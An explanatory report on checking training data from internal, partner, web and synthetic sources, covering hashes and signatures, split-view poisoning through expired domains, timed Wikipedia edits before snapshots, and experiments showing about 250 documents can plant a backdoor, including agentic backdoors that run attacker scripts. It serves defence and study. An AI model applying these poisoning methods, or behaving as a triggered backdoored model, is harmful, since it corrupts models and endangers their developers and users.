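# Verifying training data from outside, partner and synthetic sources before it enters a training pipeline

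## What is checked before data enters training, and whom each check trusts

To train a large language model, software runs an enormous amount of text through it and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts that text well. The model's behaviour comes from this data rather than from rules written by programmers, so anyone who can alter the data can alter the model. Verifying training data means establishing, before training begins, what the developer can reasonably believe about files that someone else may have written, stored or tampered with.

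Most checks on training data have to happen before training. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, explains that a trained model stores what it learned from its documents as weights, not as readable text. By default, nothing in the weights points back to a document, so a developer who finds bad behaviour in a finished model cannot look up the page responsible.

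### From source to training run

Under the European Union's AI Act, anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market must publish a summary of its training data on a set template, and since August 2026 regulators can fine those who don't. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the template's main headings for sources: publicly available datasets, private datasets, scraped data, user data and synthetic data. For security, a coarser grouping into four classes, based on who held the data before the developer did, is more useful. Internal data is what the developer makes itself, partner data comes from a supplier under contract, external data comes from the public, and synthetic data comes from another model.

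One model can draw on all four kinds of data. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the model's external data includes text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and pages that OpenAI's own crawler fetched. The partner data includes private third-party datasets, which OpenAI does not name. The internal data includes people's interactions with ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, subject to their privacy settings. The synthetic data came partly from the earlier models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

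The line between internal and outside data is blurry. OpenAI's servers record the chats, but members of the public type half of the text. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) mentions a clearer case of internal data, which comes from employees' use of internal-only model versions. Synthetic data can involve outside sources too, since OpenAI also used third-party models to generate it. Hohensinner and colleagues warn that training on another model's output adds a second layer of unknown sources.

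The summaries are weak evidence because they identify the kinds of sources but contain very little about how anyone checked them. In *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group that found 80 of the summaries, complains of vague and incomplete information. The European Commission designed the template largely for copyright holders and others with legal rights to exercise, and made allowance for trade secrets.

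Developers clean data after collecting it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions deduplication, which removes repeated text, and classification, which sorts documents automatically. The remaining data goes into pre-training, the first stage, which uses very large general datasets. Post-training then uses smaller, selected datasets to shape the model into an assistant. Some of the people who contribute to post-training are paid workers whom Anthropic reaches through data work platforms. For instance, they pick the better of several answers or try to provoke bad ones. A dataset's stage depends on how a developer uses it, and Hohensinner and colleagues point out that one developer's pre-training data can be another's fine-tuning data.

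Software does nearly all the checking because training datasets are too large for people to check by hand. OpenAI says the training text for GPT-6 Astra contains more than 10 trillion tokens, which are fragments of text that average about three quarters of an English word. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need more than 50,000 years to read it all.

### Four questions about one file

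Suppose a supplier sends a developer a file of ten thousand programming problems with solutions. The developer may want to check the file's integrity, authenticity, provenance and harmlessness. Integrity means the file is unchanged since some stated point, such as its release by the supplier. Authenticity means the file really comes from the supplier. Provenance is the record of where the problems came from and what people did to them, including who wrote them, who edited them and what the supplier threw out. Harmlessness means a model could learn from the content without picking up something an attacker put there.

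A good result on one of these checks doesn't guarantee a good result on the others, though people often assume it does. A file might arrive exactly as the supplier sent it, with a valid signature and an accurate list of authors, and still contain twenty solutions in which one author deliberately left a security hole. An unsigned file that has passed through a dozen hands on a public forum might be fine to train on, but the developer has no easy way to find out.

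### Hashes, signatures and manifests

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change gives a completely different one. HAVAL, a hash function from 1992, turns the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into a string of 64 characters beginning b89c551c. Change "dog" to "cog" and the string begins 60983bb8. If the supplier announced the first value and the developer's copy produces the second, the copy fails the check. The developer learns that something changed, though not what, or whether anyone meant harm by it. (Researchers broke HAVAL in 2004, and current systems use stronger functions such as SHA-256. The principle is the same.)

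The weak point of a hash check is the published hash, because an attacker who can replace both the file and the hash beside it on the download page can make them match. A developer who relies on a hash is therefore trusting whoever published it and the channel it arrived through.

Digital signatures deal with part of this. The signer keeps a private key secret and shares a matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure that the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, has standardised for AI. A program uses the private key to sign the files, and anyone with the public key can verify the signature. An attacker without the private key can still alter the files but cannot produce a valid signature for the altered version, so the check covers authenticity as well as integrity.

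Datasets rarely consist of one file, so the standard relies on a manifest, a list of every file in the bundle with its hash. One signature covers the whole list. If a file changes, its hash no longer matches its entry, so the developer knows which file to remove. An attacker cannot edit the list to match altered files without breaking the signature. The bundle can hold datasets as well as model weights. The signature is stored in a separate file, so developers can verify the data without repackaging it.

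Maruseac and colleagues write that a successful check confirms a model as "untampered and authentic". That is right if "untampered" means untampered since signing. The check also depends on the signer keeping the private key secret, because a thief with the key can sign anything and the result will verify. The signature need not include any information about where the training data came from. Adding such details to the format was still future work when the standard came out in June 2025.

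### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Data poisoning means placing or altering training data so that the resulting model behaves as an attacker wants. The crude kind, which Banerjee and Aarne (2026) call sabotage in *AI Integrity*, makes the model perform worse. They think it is relatively easy to catch because ordinary performance tests will show the drop. They worry more about subversion, where the model stays capable but its behaviour serves the attacker.

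An attacker can use training data to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that the model learns in training and shows only when a certain input, called the trigger, is present. For example, an attacker might publish documents in which an odd string of characters always comes just before insecure code. A model that trains on them can learn to write insecure code when it sees the string. Ordinary users and the developer's testers never type the string, so the model looks fine.

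A trigger can also be a whole context. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model that inserts subtle bugs only where it detects signs of American software, such as naming styles that federal contractors use. The attacker could also require a second trigger, such as a particular company's name, so that the developer's tests would be unlikely to set off the backdoor. The scenario is fictional and set in 2028, but Banerjee and Aarne consider basic backdoors technically feasible already, and they cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant one.

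They name the poisoning of pre-training data and of post-training data as the main routes of attack. The two require quite different access. Much pre-training text comes from the open web, where anyone can publish. Post-training datasets are smaller and more carefully chosen, so an attacker probably has to gain access to a supplier or to the developer's own systems, but each poisoned example makes up a larger share of the data.

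Ordinary data security gives little protection against poisoned training data. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025), a memo from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, concludes that familiar measures such as access controls and encryption address many risks to AI data but not this one, for which it calls for filters. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading or altering a stored file, but it doesn't help if the data was already poisoned when it arrived.

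A filter is an automatic check that inspects the content of data and removes what looks harmful. For illegal material, OpenAI lists keyword rules, classifiers (models that sort content into categories) and hash-matching, in which the developer compares files' hashes with those of known bad files and removes any that match. Relying on a filter means trusting the people who wrote its rules or trained its classifier to have anticipated the attack. That is reasonable for a known illegal image, but a new, arbitrary trigger invented by an attacker is much harder to anticipate. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions poisoning in its public summary.

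### Two meanings of integrity

Some of the confusion comes from the word "integrity", which *The Intelligence Community Data Management Lexicon* (2022) defines in two ways. The lexicon is a glossary from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. Its first definition is how far people can rely on data because of its "provenance, pedigree, lineage" and its conformance with rules about how it relates to other data. The second is the degree to which data in transit has "verifiably not been changed unexpectedly" by a person or a non-person entity (in practice, software or a machine).

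The glossary defines the three nouns in the first part separately. Provenance is the data's origin and history of custody. Lineage is the path it took and the alterations along that path. Pedigree is an assessment of its quality, together with the processing steps behind it. Outside the intelligence agencies, "provenance" often covers lineage too. Somebody has to investigate this history and decide whether it is good enough. The second part is much narrower, and a computer with a trustworthy reference hash can check it without any judgement.

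Both ideas reappear in a footnote to *AI Data Security*, an information sheet that the US National Security Agency issued in May 2025 with other American agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. The footnote is attached to a recommendation to use hashes and checksums (simpler fingerprints that catch accidental damage) when data is stored or transported. Those tools are exactly suited to the second idea but do nothing for the first. *AI Data Security* also says that hashes safeguard a dataset's "authenticity", which overstates what they do, since anybody can compute a hash. It does recommend signatures and provenance records elsewhere, but a reader who stopped at the hashing advice and the two-part definition below it could easily think that one check covered both parts.

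Developers routinely change data, for example by cropping images or deleting duplicates, and after any change the data no longer matches its old hash. The NSA and its partners want the original version signed, and each later revision signed by the person who made it, so that every expected change can be traced to someone.

Checksums, hashes and signatures can only show whether data has changed since it was hashed or signed. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies in several allied countries describe this limit in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance released in March 2026. They write that these checks verify integrity only "against the source" and do not cover modifications made before publication.

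An attacker could add twenty bad solutions to the supplier's copy of the file of programming problems on Monday. If the supplier doesn't notice and hashes and signs the file on Tuesday, every check will pass when the developer downloads it on Wednesday, because it is exactly the file that the supplier published. The signature also covers the bad solutions, so nobody can remove them without invalidating it. The developer can conclude only that the file has not changed since Tuesday, and must rely on the supplier's care for anything that happened before then.

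NCSC-NZ and its partners expect lineage tracking, which is still in development, to do better by showing every change to a dataset since its creation. Checks could then start from the original dataset, provided the people keeping the record are honest and competent. Pages crawled from the open web may have no earlier version to check against. The NSA and its partners note that there is no original curated version to hash. The developer can hash a page on arrival to detect later changes, but this doesn't show whether the content was sound when it arrived.

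A developer's trust level for a source is how much it assumes about that source without checking. This level should depend on who could alter the data before it is first hashed or signed. Who could do so varies by source class, and so does the question that is hardest to answer.

| Source class | Who controls the data before it arrives | Hardest question |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | The developer's staff and systems; users, for the text they type | Is it unchanged? Many people and programs have good reason to edit it, so a hostile edit can pass for routine work. |
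| Partner | The supplier, its subcontractors and its workers | Where did it come from? A signature identifies the company and leaves the authors unknown. |
| External | Anyone who can publish or edit a web page | Who sent it? Most authors sign nothing, and many are anonymous. |
| Synthetic | Whoever runs the generator, and whoever supplied the generator's own training data | Is its content harmless? Faults in the generator can pass into text that looks ordinary. |

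## Web datasets shipped as lists of links

Unlike most pages crawled from the open web, the images in large public image datasets have an earlier version to check against. Each entry in such a dataset pairs an image with a caption, and developers use millions of these pairs to train models that recognise or generate pictures. A curator downloads every image once to build the dataset but usually publishes only the captions and the images' web addresses. Developers then download the images from those addresses, sometimes years later.

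*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could take over some of the web addresses in a published list before developers download the content, for as little as 60 US dollars. It also described an attack on the copies of Wikipedia that many developers train on. The paper made hash checks standard advice for web datasets, and the NSA and its partners repeated its main recommendations in 2025.

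### Why curators publish links

Curators distribute links partly because the images take up so much space. LAION-5B, from the non-profit organisation LAION, is a list of about five billion links, and the images behind it would fill several hundred terabytes. Many web images are also under copyright or show private people, so a curator who handed out copies could get into legal trouble. A link leaves the image on its owner's server, where the owner can still take it down.

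Newer datasets are also shipped as lists of links. *DataComp* (2023) introduced CommonPool, a table of 12.8 billion image links with captions. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of the dataset, points out that anyone who wants the images has to scrape the web again.

### Split-view poisoning

The holder of a domain name only leases it, and when they stop paying, anyone can register it. The new holder then receives every request for the old site's images and can send back any picture they like.

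Suppose a curator indexes a photo of an apple on a gardening blog in 2021. The blogger lets the domain lapse in 2022, and an attacker buys it. A developer who downloads the dataset in 2023 gets the attacker's picture with the caption "apple". Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning because the curator and the developer see different data at the same address.

The attacker cannot edit the captions or add links to the curator's list, so a signature on the list would still verify. But the list is public, so the attacker can search it for useful captions and buy the domains their links point to. The attacker doesn't need to guess when somebody will download the dataset, because every download after the purchase gets the attacker's images. *Echoes of the Past* (Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) describes another use of expired domains, in which attackers re-register them to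 serve malicious content to people who still trust the old site.

To find out how many images were exposed, Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets, three of faces and seven of captioned images. They looked up every domain from two data centres in May and August 2022, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it. They then checked which of the expired domains a registrar was offering for sale. These are their results for six of the datasets:

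| Dataset | Released | Images | Share on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |

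Older datasets were generally more exposed, but COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out. An attacker with $1,000 could already have bought the domains behind 0.1 percent of its images, because some domains had lapsed while the dataset was being collected, which took nearly a year.

Even these small percentages could be enough to poison a model, since earlier experiments had done so with only 0.01 percent of the data. At July 2023 prices, control of that share of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, would have cost $60. The prices and lookups are now more than three years old, so the $60 figure describes the datasets as they stood then.

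This attack only matters if people still download the datasets. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90 percent of the images they controlled, including some from each of the six domains. Over six months they saw more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Their server answered every image request with a "not found" error, so nobody received a bad image.

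The researchers used their own copy of LAION-400M to test the effect on a model. For each of ten target words, such as "apple", they found 1,000 captions containing the word whose images sat on cheap domains. They replaced all 1,000 images with a single unrelated picture, then trained a model that matches images to text. The model put the wrong label on the chosen picture for 60 percent of the targets. In a second test, they attached harmless pictures to captions that the dataset marked as unsafe, and about 90 percent of those pictures then set off an image generator's filter for sexual content. Each target required changing 0.00025 percent of the dataset. The attacker changed how the model treated particular pictures but didn't gain general control over it.

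Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. They looked for domains where both the owner and the images had changed since the dataset's release. In Conceptual Captions 3M, the only confirmed match belonged to a domain reseller who answered every image request with an advertisement. They found no matches in LAION-400M, but that search was weaker. Nobody had kept the original image files, so they had to compare numerical summaries of the images, and they inspected only a sample of the domains with changes. About 175 million of the 408 million images had changed by April 2022, within half a year of the release, so an attacker's replacements would have been very hard to spot.

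### Checking hashes at download

As a defence, Carlini and colleagues recommend that the curator compute a hash of each image when building the dataset and publish the hash beside the link and caption. The developer's software then hashes each image it downloads and discards any that don't match. To pass the check, an attacker would need a poisoned image with the same hash as the original, and nobody knows how to make one for a strong function such as SHA-256.

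Checking downloaded images against the curator's hashes stops split-view poisoning completely, as long as developers can trust the curator. Like any hash check, it misses images that were already malicious when the curator hashed them. A dishonest or hacked curator could also give different lists to different developers. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of the links, captions and hashes, so that outsiders could notice if the lists differed.

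Published hashes help only if software compares them with the downloaded images. FaceScrub and PubFig already had image hashes in 2022, but of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one checked them. LAION-5B came with hashes of the links and captions, which an attacker leaves unchanged. Downloaders often run other checks, but these don't replace comparing image hashes. *Theia* (2026) describes a downloader for Incidents1M, another dataset published as links, that rejects incomplete files and error pages disguised as images. An attacker's picture would pass both tests if it was a complete image file.

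### What the check throws away

Hash checks discard usable data because harmless changes fail them too. For example, a curator might index a photo on a bakery's website with the caption "sourdough loaf on a wooden board". Later, the bakery's web designer compresses the photo further so that the page loads faster. The loaf looks the same and the caption still fits, but the file no longer matches its hash, so the developer's software discards it. The same would happen if the designer cropped the photo, shrank it or uploaded a sharper version.

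Carlini and colleagues measured this loss on Conceptual Captions 3M, for which they had the original images from 2018. When they downloaded the dataset again in 2023, 2.9 million of the 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million, a third of the original set, still had the same hash and would have passed the check.

Nearly all of those 55 changes were probably harmless. In 2022, only about one image in 100 was hosted on an expired domain, and an attacker with $1,000 could have bought the domains for fewer than one in 1,000. A developer who enforced the check would have discarded more than half of the dataset to exclude the fraction of a percent that such an attacker could have controlled.

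A perceptual hash would keep the picture of the loaf in the dataset, because it gives similar-looking images the same or nearly the same fingerprint. COYO-700M comes with perceptual hashes, but a competent attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its hash matches the original's. A developer might do better to look up who owns each domain, as Carlini and colleagues did when they searched for real attacks, and discard changed images only where the domain has a new owner. This would keep most harmlessly changed images but would miss an attacker who broke into the bakery's website.

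Reviewers for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, where the paper appeared, objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, so it exposes no new flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked this protection, and that LAION-400M's curators had made the hashes optional because "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one". The fix was old, as the reviewers said, but the losses on Conceptual Captions explain much of why people hadn't adopted it.

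### Hashes and fixed copies since 2023

By the paper's final version in 2024, SHA-256 hashes had been published for the images in six datasets: Conceptual Captions 3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. CommonPool's curators also included hashes, with the note "Safeguard for data poisoning". But three large datasets released soon after the paper's first version, including Falcon RefinedWeb, had no hashes.

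In December 2023, a Stanford researcher reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse images, and LAION withdrew the dataset. LAION (2024) compared the hashes it had already computed because of the poisoning study with lists from child-protection organisations, and removed 2,236 links without opening any of them. The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, is still a list of links. Its hashes protect only developers who run the check, although LAION writes that they ensure no unknown images can enter a training set built from the dataset.

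Many developers may not be running a hash check. About three quarters of the requests to Carlini and colleagues' domains seemed to come from one download tool, img2dataset. The researchers added a hash check to the tool, but it is off by default, according to the tool's page on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. The page recommends the check to people who want to be "extra safe" and warns that it also discards some good images.

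Recent downloads show how many links have gone dead. *LEMoN* (2024), a paper on finding mislabelled data, reports that 9.96 million of the 12.8 million images in DataComp's small dataset were still available in November 2024, and that some images didn't fit their captions at all because they had changed since they were indexed. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a much bigger crawl, which had tried 372 million DataComp links by April 2026 and fetched 76 percent. Neither figure accounts for images that have changed, so a hash check would discard more.

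In the 2026 crawl, the domain name could not be found for 2.9 percent of the links, or nearly 11 million. This is the nearest recent equivalent to the old count of expired domains, and it is about four times the share in LAION-400M in 2022. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the datasets are different and Carlini and colleagues required four failed lookups and checked whether the domains were for sale. Some of the 11 million links may have failed temporarily, and others may point to names that nobody can buy. Still, the figure gives no reason to think that the problem has gone away.

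The simplest way to prevent split-view poisoning is to publish the images themselves, where the law allows it. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) can keep copies of all its images because its curators understand them to be in the public domain. *MONET* (2026) goes further and includes the image files for 103.8 million image–text pairs, of which 46.3 million come from LAION-2B-en. Developers who use MONET don't have to download images from the original websites, so later changes there can't affect them. But if an attacker bought a domain before MONET's makers downloaded from it, the dataset could contain the attacker's image.

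### Frontrunning Wikipedia's snapshots

Wikipedia forbids developers to crawl its live site and instead publishes snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. In 2022, it took snapshots of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time is unlikely to be in a snapshot. Carlini and colleagues realised that attackers can instead make an edit just before a snapshot, which they call frontrunning poisoning. The snapshot keeps the malicious edit even if a volunteer reverts it ten minutes later.

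The timing is predictable because several programs copy the articles in a fixed order, each working through its own block. The whole job takes nearly a day, and Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, publishes live information about its progress. If a program copied an article five hours after the start of the last snapshot, it will probably reach it about five hours after the start of the next one. With *t* for the time when a program copies the article and *s* for the time when the snapshot starts, the prediction is:

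*t*(next) ≈ *s*(next) + [*t*(last) − *s*(last)]

Wikipedia doesn't publish *t*(last), but an attacker can work it out from the edit history. The copying must have happened after the last edit included in the snapshot and before the first edit left out. Edits to neighbouring articles narrow this window, since the program copies articles in order. Carlini and colleagues used this method to estimate past copying times to within 27 minutes on average, and to predict the next ones to within about 30 minutes in most cases. An attacker could therefore expect to place an edit within an hour of the copying. In 18 months of edit records, about 32 percent of reversions took more than an hour.

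The attacker has to edit an article early enough for the snapshot to include the change, but late enough that volunteers don't revert it first. Carlini and colleagues calculated the best moment, using cautious assumptions about both risks, and found that 6.5 percent of malicious edits would end up in the snapshot. That is a success rate of about one in 15 for a single attempt, and an attacker who cared about only a few articles could keep trying. The figure is often repeated as a claim that an attacker could poison 6.5 percent of Wikipedia, but that would require editing every article once, and Wikipedia would ban the attacker long before they finished. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the most vulnerable had a rate of 25.3 percent. Carlini and colleagues calculated all these figures from past records and made no edits themselves.

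Hashes don't protect against frontrunning, because Wikipedia would compute them from a snapshot that already contains the bad edit. Carlini and colleagues instead propose two changes to the timing of snapshots.

One defense is to copy the articles in random order. An attacker would then have to keep an edit in place for the whole snapshot to be sure it was copied. English Wikipedia took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so an edit would be live for about a tenth of a 24-hour snapshot, and roughly 90 percent of such edits would not be copied, provided the attacker didn't keep restoring them from new accounts.

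Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot before releasing it, while volunteers review recent edits, and then apply their corrections to the snapshot. It should apply only corrections from trusted moderators, since an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text. Carlini and colleagues estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that moderators catch from 50 to 90 percent.

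Both measures depend on someone noticing the edit. They are weaker for articles few people read and for languages with few moderators, and they may fail against a subtle change that looks correct to a human reader. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the vulnerability before the paper came out. Carlini and colleagues had no comparable remedy for general web crawls such as Common Crawl, because these have no trusted original to hash and no moderators to wait for.

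## Planted text on the open web and how little of it is needed

Without a trusted original to compare it with, a developer can judge a crawled web page only by its content and the site it came from. How much protection this gives depends partly on how much text an attacker needs to plant. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. Large models would then be safer, because developers train them on more text. In a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, the attacker would have to plant 10 billion, which would be very hard.

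Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every size of model they tried. The poisoned share of the training data hardly mattered in their experiments. The team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

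### The 250-document experiment

Souly's team trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (also called weights). They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a fixed amount of computing power. The smallest model therefore trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on about 260 billion. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text.

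The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. Each document began with a little ordinary text, then a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They tested each model on 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of its output, meaning how unpredictable the text was. An increase of more than 50 meant visibly worse text. They ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

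The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the extra text did not protect it.

This is probably because clean text almost never contains the trigger and so doesn't teach the model any other response to it. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may make up for any dilution.

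The same pattern held for a second behaviour, switching from English to German, and for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, the backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to work more than 80 percent of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 or 100,000 examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, where the results also depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the dataset. This is weaker support because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold.

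The finding applies to backdoors, not to every kind of poisoning. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) examines how random corruption lowers a model's general quality, and in that case the damage depends on the share of the data that is poisoned. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore has to plant more text as the dataset grows.

In the 2025 experiments, mixing extra clean data in with the poison made almost no difference to backdoors. This contradicts advice from the NSA and its partners, who had suggested five months earlier that developers add clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples. Training on clean data after the poison did slowly weaken a backdoor, but a developer can do this only if it knows which data is clean.

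### Harmful behaviour and later training

The gibberish backdoor was convenient to study because researchers can measure it as soon as pre-training ends, but it is fairly harmless. Anthropic says in its summary of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that produce insecure code or bypass safety rules. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data.

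Souly and colleagues also didn't put their models through realistic post-training. They tried a simplified version on the models that switched to German, fine-tuning them on German questions with English answers. A hundred of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 percent, and 2,000 cut it almost to zero in another model. But the examples targeted exactly the behaviour the researchers had planted. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted would have to hope that its ordinary post-training happened to cover it.

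Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more dangerous backdoor. They poisoned only the pre-training data, then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. When the agent saw a file path containing a certain company's name, it was meant to download and run a script from the attacker's server. Clean post-training didn't remove the backdoor, and larger models were more vulnerable in these tests. With poison making up 0.1 percent of the text, the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 percent of the test prompts, compared with 51.9 percent for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1 percent for one with 600 million.

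However, 0.1 percent of the text was about 500,000 documents. In a single run with only 2,500 documents and a different trigger, a rare string of characters, the attack worked on 1.4 percent of prompts. That run used ten times as many documents as the gibberish experiment and had a far weaker effect. Complex behaviour therefore seems to need much more planted text. The number of documents needed might still stay constant as datasets grow, but Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so they did not test this.

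Planted opinions seem to last less well than planted commands. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, poisoning 0.1 percent of the tokens raised the preference for the favoured company from 52.5 to 71.5 percent. After clean fine-tuning, the poisoned model's preference fell to 54.0 percent, compared with 51.3 percent for a clean model. Smaller models kept more of the bias, the opposite of what happened with the malicious command. Fine-tuning may correct an opinion more easily because an opinion with no trigger comes up in ordinary conversation, but nobody has tested that explanation.

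### Getting planted text into the dataset

All these researchers added the poisoned text directly to the training data. A real attacker has to get it there through the web, and Anthropic argues that this was always the main obstacle. Someone who could guarantee that one poisoned page would enter a dataset could make the page longer to include more poisoned text.

Graf and colleagues estimated the chance of getting in through public comment sections. They took pages from Common Crawl, replaced existing comments in their stored copies with planted ones, and ran the pages through the published filters of Dolma 3, an open training dataset. They multiplied three probabilities:

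*P*(included) = *P*(page has comments) × *P*(comment survives text extraction) × *P*(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker who tried pages at random would therefore succeed about once in 750 attempts. At that rate, getting 250 poisoned pages into the dataset would take roughly 190,000 attempts. Graf's team estimated 100,000 to a million, which they consider feasible with automated commenting.

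This estimate may be too favourable to the attacker. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words of fluent prose, while the documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens and were mostly gibberish. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments can plant a backdoor. The researchers also posted nothing on live websites, so they didn't test spam protection. Fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments let people post without an account.

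Ordinary filters remove a lot of planted text, but they screen for low quality rather than malice. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined 158 documents from Poison Fountain, a project that supplies text meant to damage AI models. The filters behind FineWeb, an open dataset, kept 27 of them, and 23 of those were defective. One common set of rules about length, symbols and everyday words accepted some poisoned documents more often than the clean versions. The planted text made short documents longer or replaced brief refusals with fluent answers, so the poisoned versions looked like better writing.

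Some developers also use a model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues found that planted gibberish survived this rewriting in 1.2 percent of documents. Rewriting also removed the trigger from 93 percent of documents meant to make a model answer harmful requests. It would probably stop the original 250-document attack, but planted claims that one company was better than another survived in 65 percent of documents.

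### How accurate a filter would have to be

A filter built to find poison might do better. Banerjee and Aarne work out how accurate it would need to be for a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model would train on 100 trillion tokens. They assume that 250 documents must still get through, so the number an attacker has to plant is:

documents planted = 250 ÷ (1 − share of poison that the filter catches)

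They take each document to be 1,150 tokens long. The table adds a 90 percent filter to the two they consider.

| Filter catches | Documents to plant | Tokens to plant | Share of 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 250 | 287,500 | 0.00000029% |
| 90% | 2,500 | 2.9 million | 0.0000029% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 29 million | 0.000029% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 287 million | 0.00029% |

By the arithmetic below, a 99.9 percent filter would be a serious obstacle to an attacker, although Banerjee and Aarne conclude that even an extraordinarily accurate filter lets through enough poison to compromise a model. The share in the bottom row is tiny, but the attacker has to produce a thousand times as many documents as without the filter and get them all into the crawl. If the attacker plants them through comments, and only one attempt in 750 gets past the ordinary filters, 250,000 documents would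 take about 190 million attempts.

With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the filter would also discard a trillion harmless tokens, about 3,500 for every poisoned token it caught in the bottom row. That is too much text for people to check by hand. Developers might accept this loss, since they already discard much more text for poor quality. The loss would do more damage if the false alarms fell mainly on one kind of text, such as code or writing about computer security.

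The document length of 1,150 tokens in this calculation is probably a mistake. The gibberish documents contained 500 characters of ordinary text and 650 random tokens on average, and adding those two numbers as if characters were tokens gives 1,150. At the researchers' own average of 1,680 tokens per document, an attacker facing the 99.9 percent filter would need 420 million tokens. The number of documents stays the same, so the error makes little difference.

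The assumption that 250 documents would still be enough matters much more. The hypothetical model is nearly 400 times larger than the largest one in the experiment, and its training data would be larger by the same factor. The experiment covered only about a twentyfold range of model sizes. The number of documents needed might stay at 250, but even a slow increase could become substantial at that scale. The results for malicious commands also suggest that a dangerous backdoor would need far more than 250 documents even without such an increase.

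The formula also assumes that the filter misses one document in a thousand at random, but whether a real filter misses a document depends on its content and style. If one poisoned document gets through because it reads like a routine technical note, others in the same style probably will too, and the attacker may need little more than 250. But if the filter recognises the style, it might catch all 250,000. Hu and colleagues found that ordinary prose planted their backdoor much more effectively than imitation chat transcripts, which a filter could spot more easily. Some poisoned documents contain nothing that a filter could recognise.

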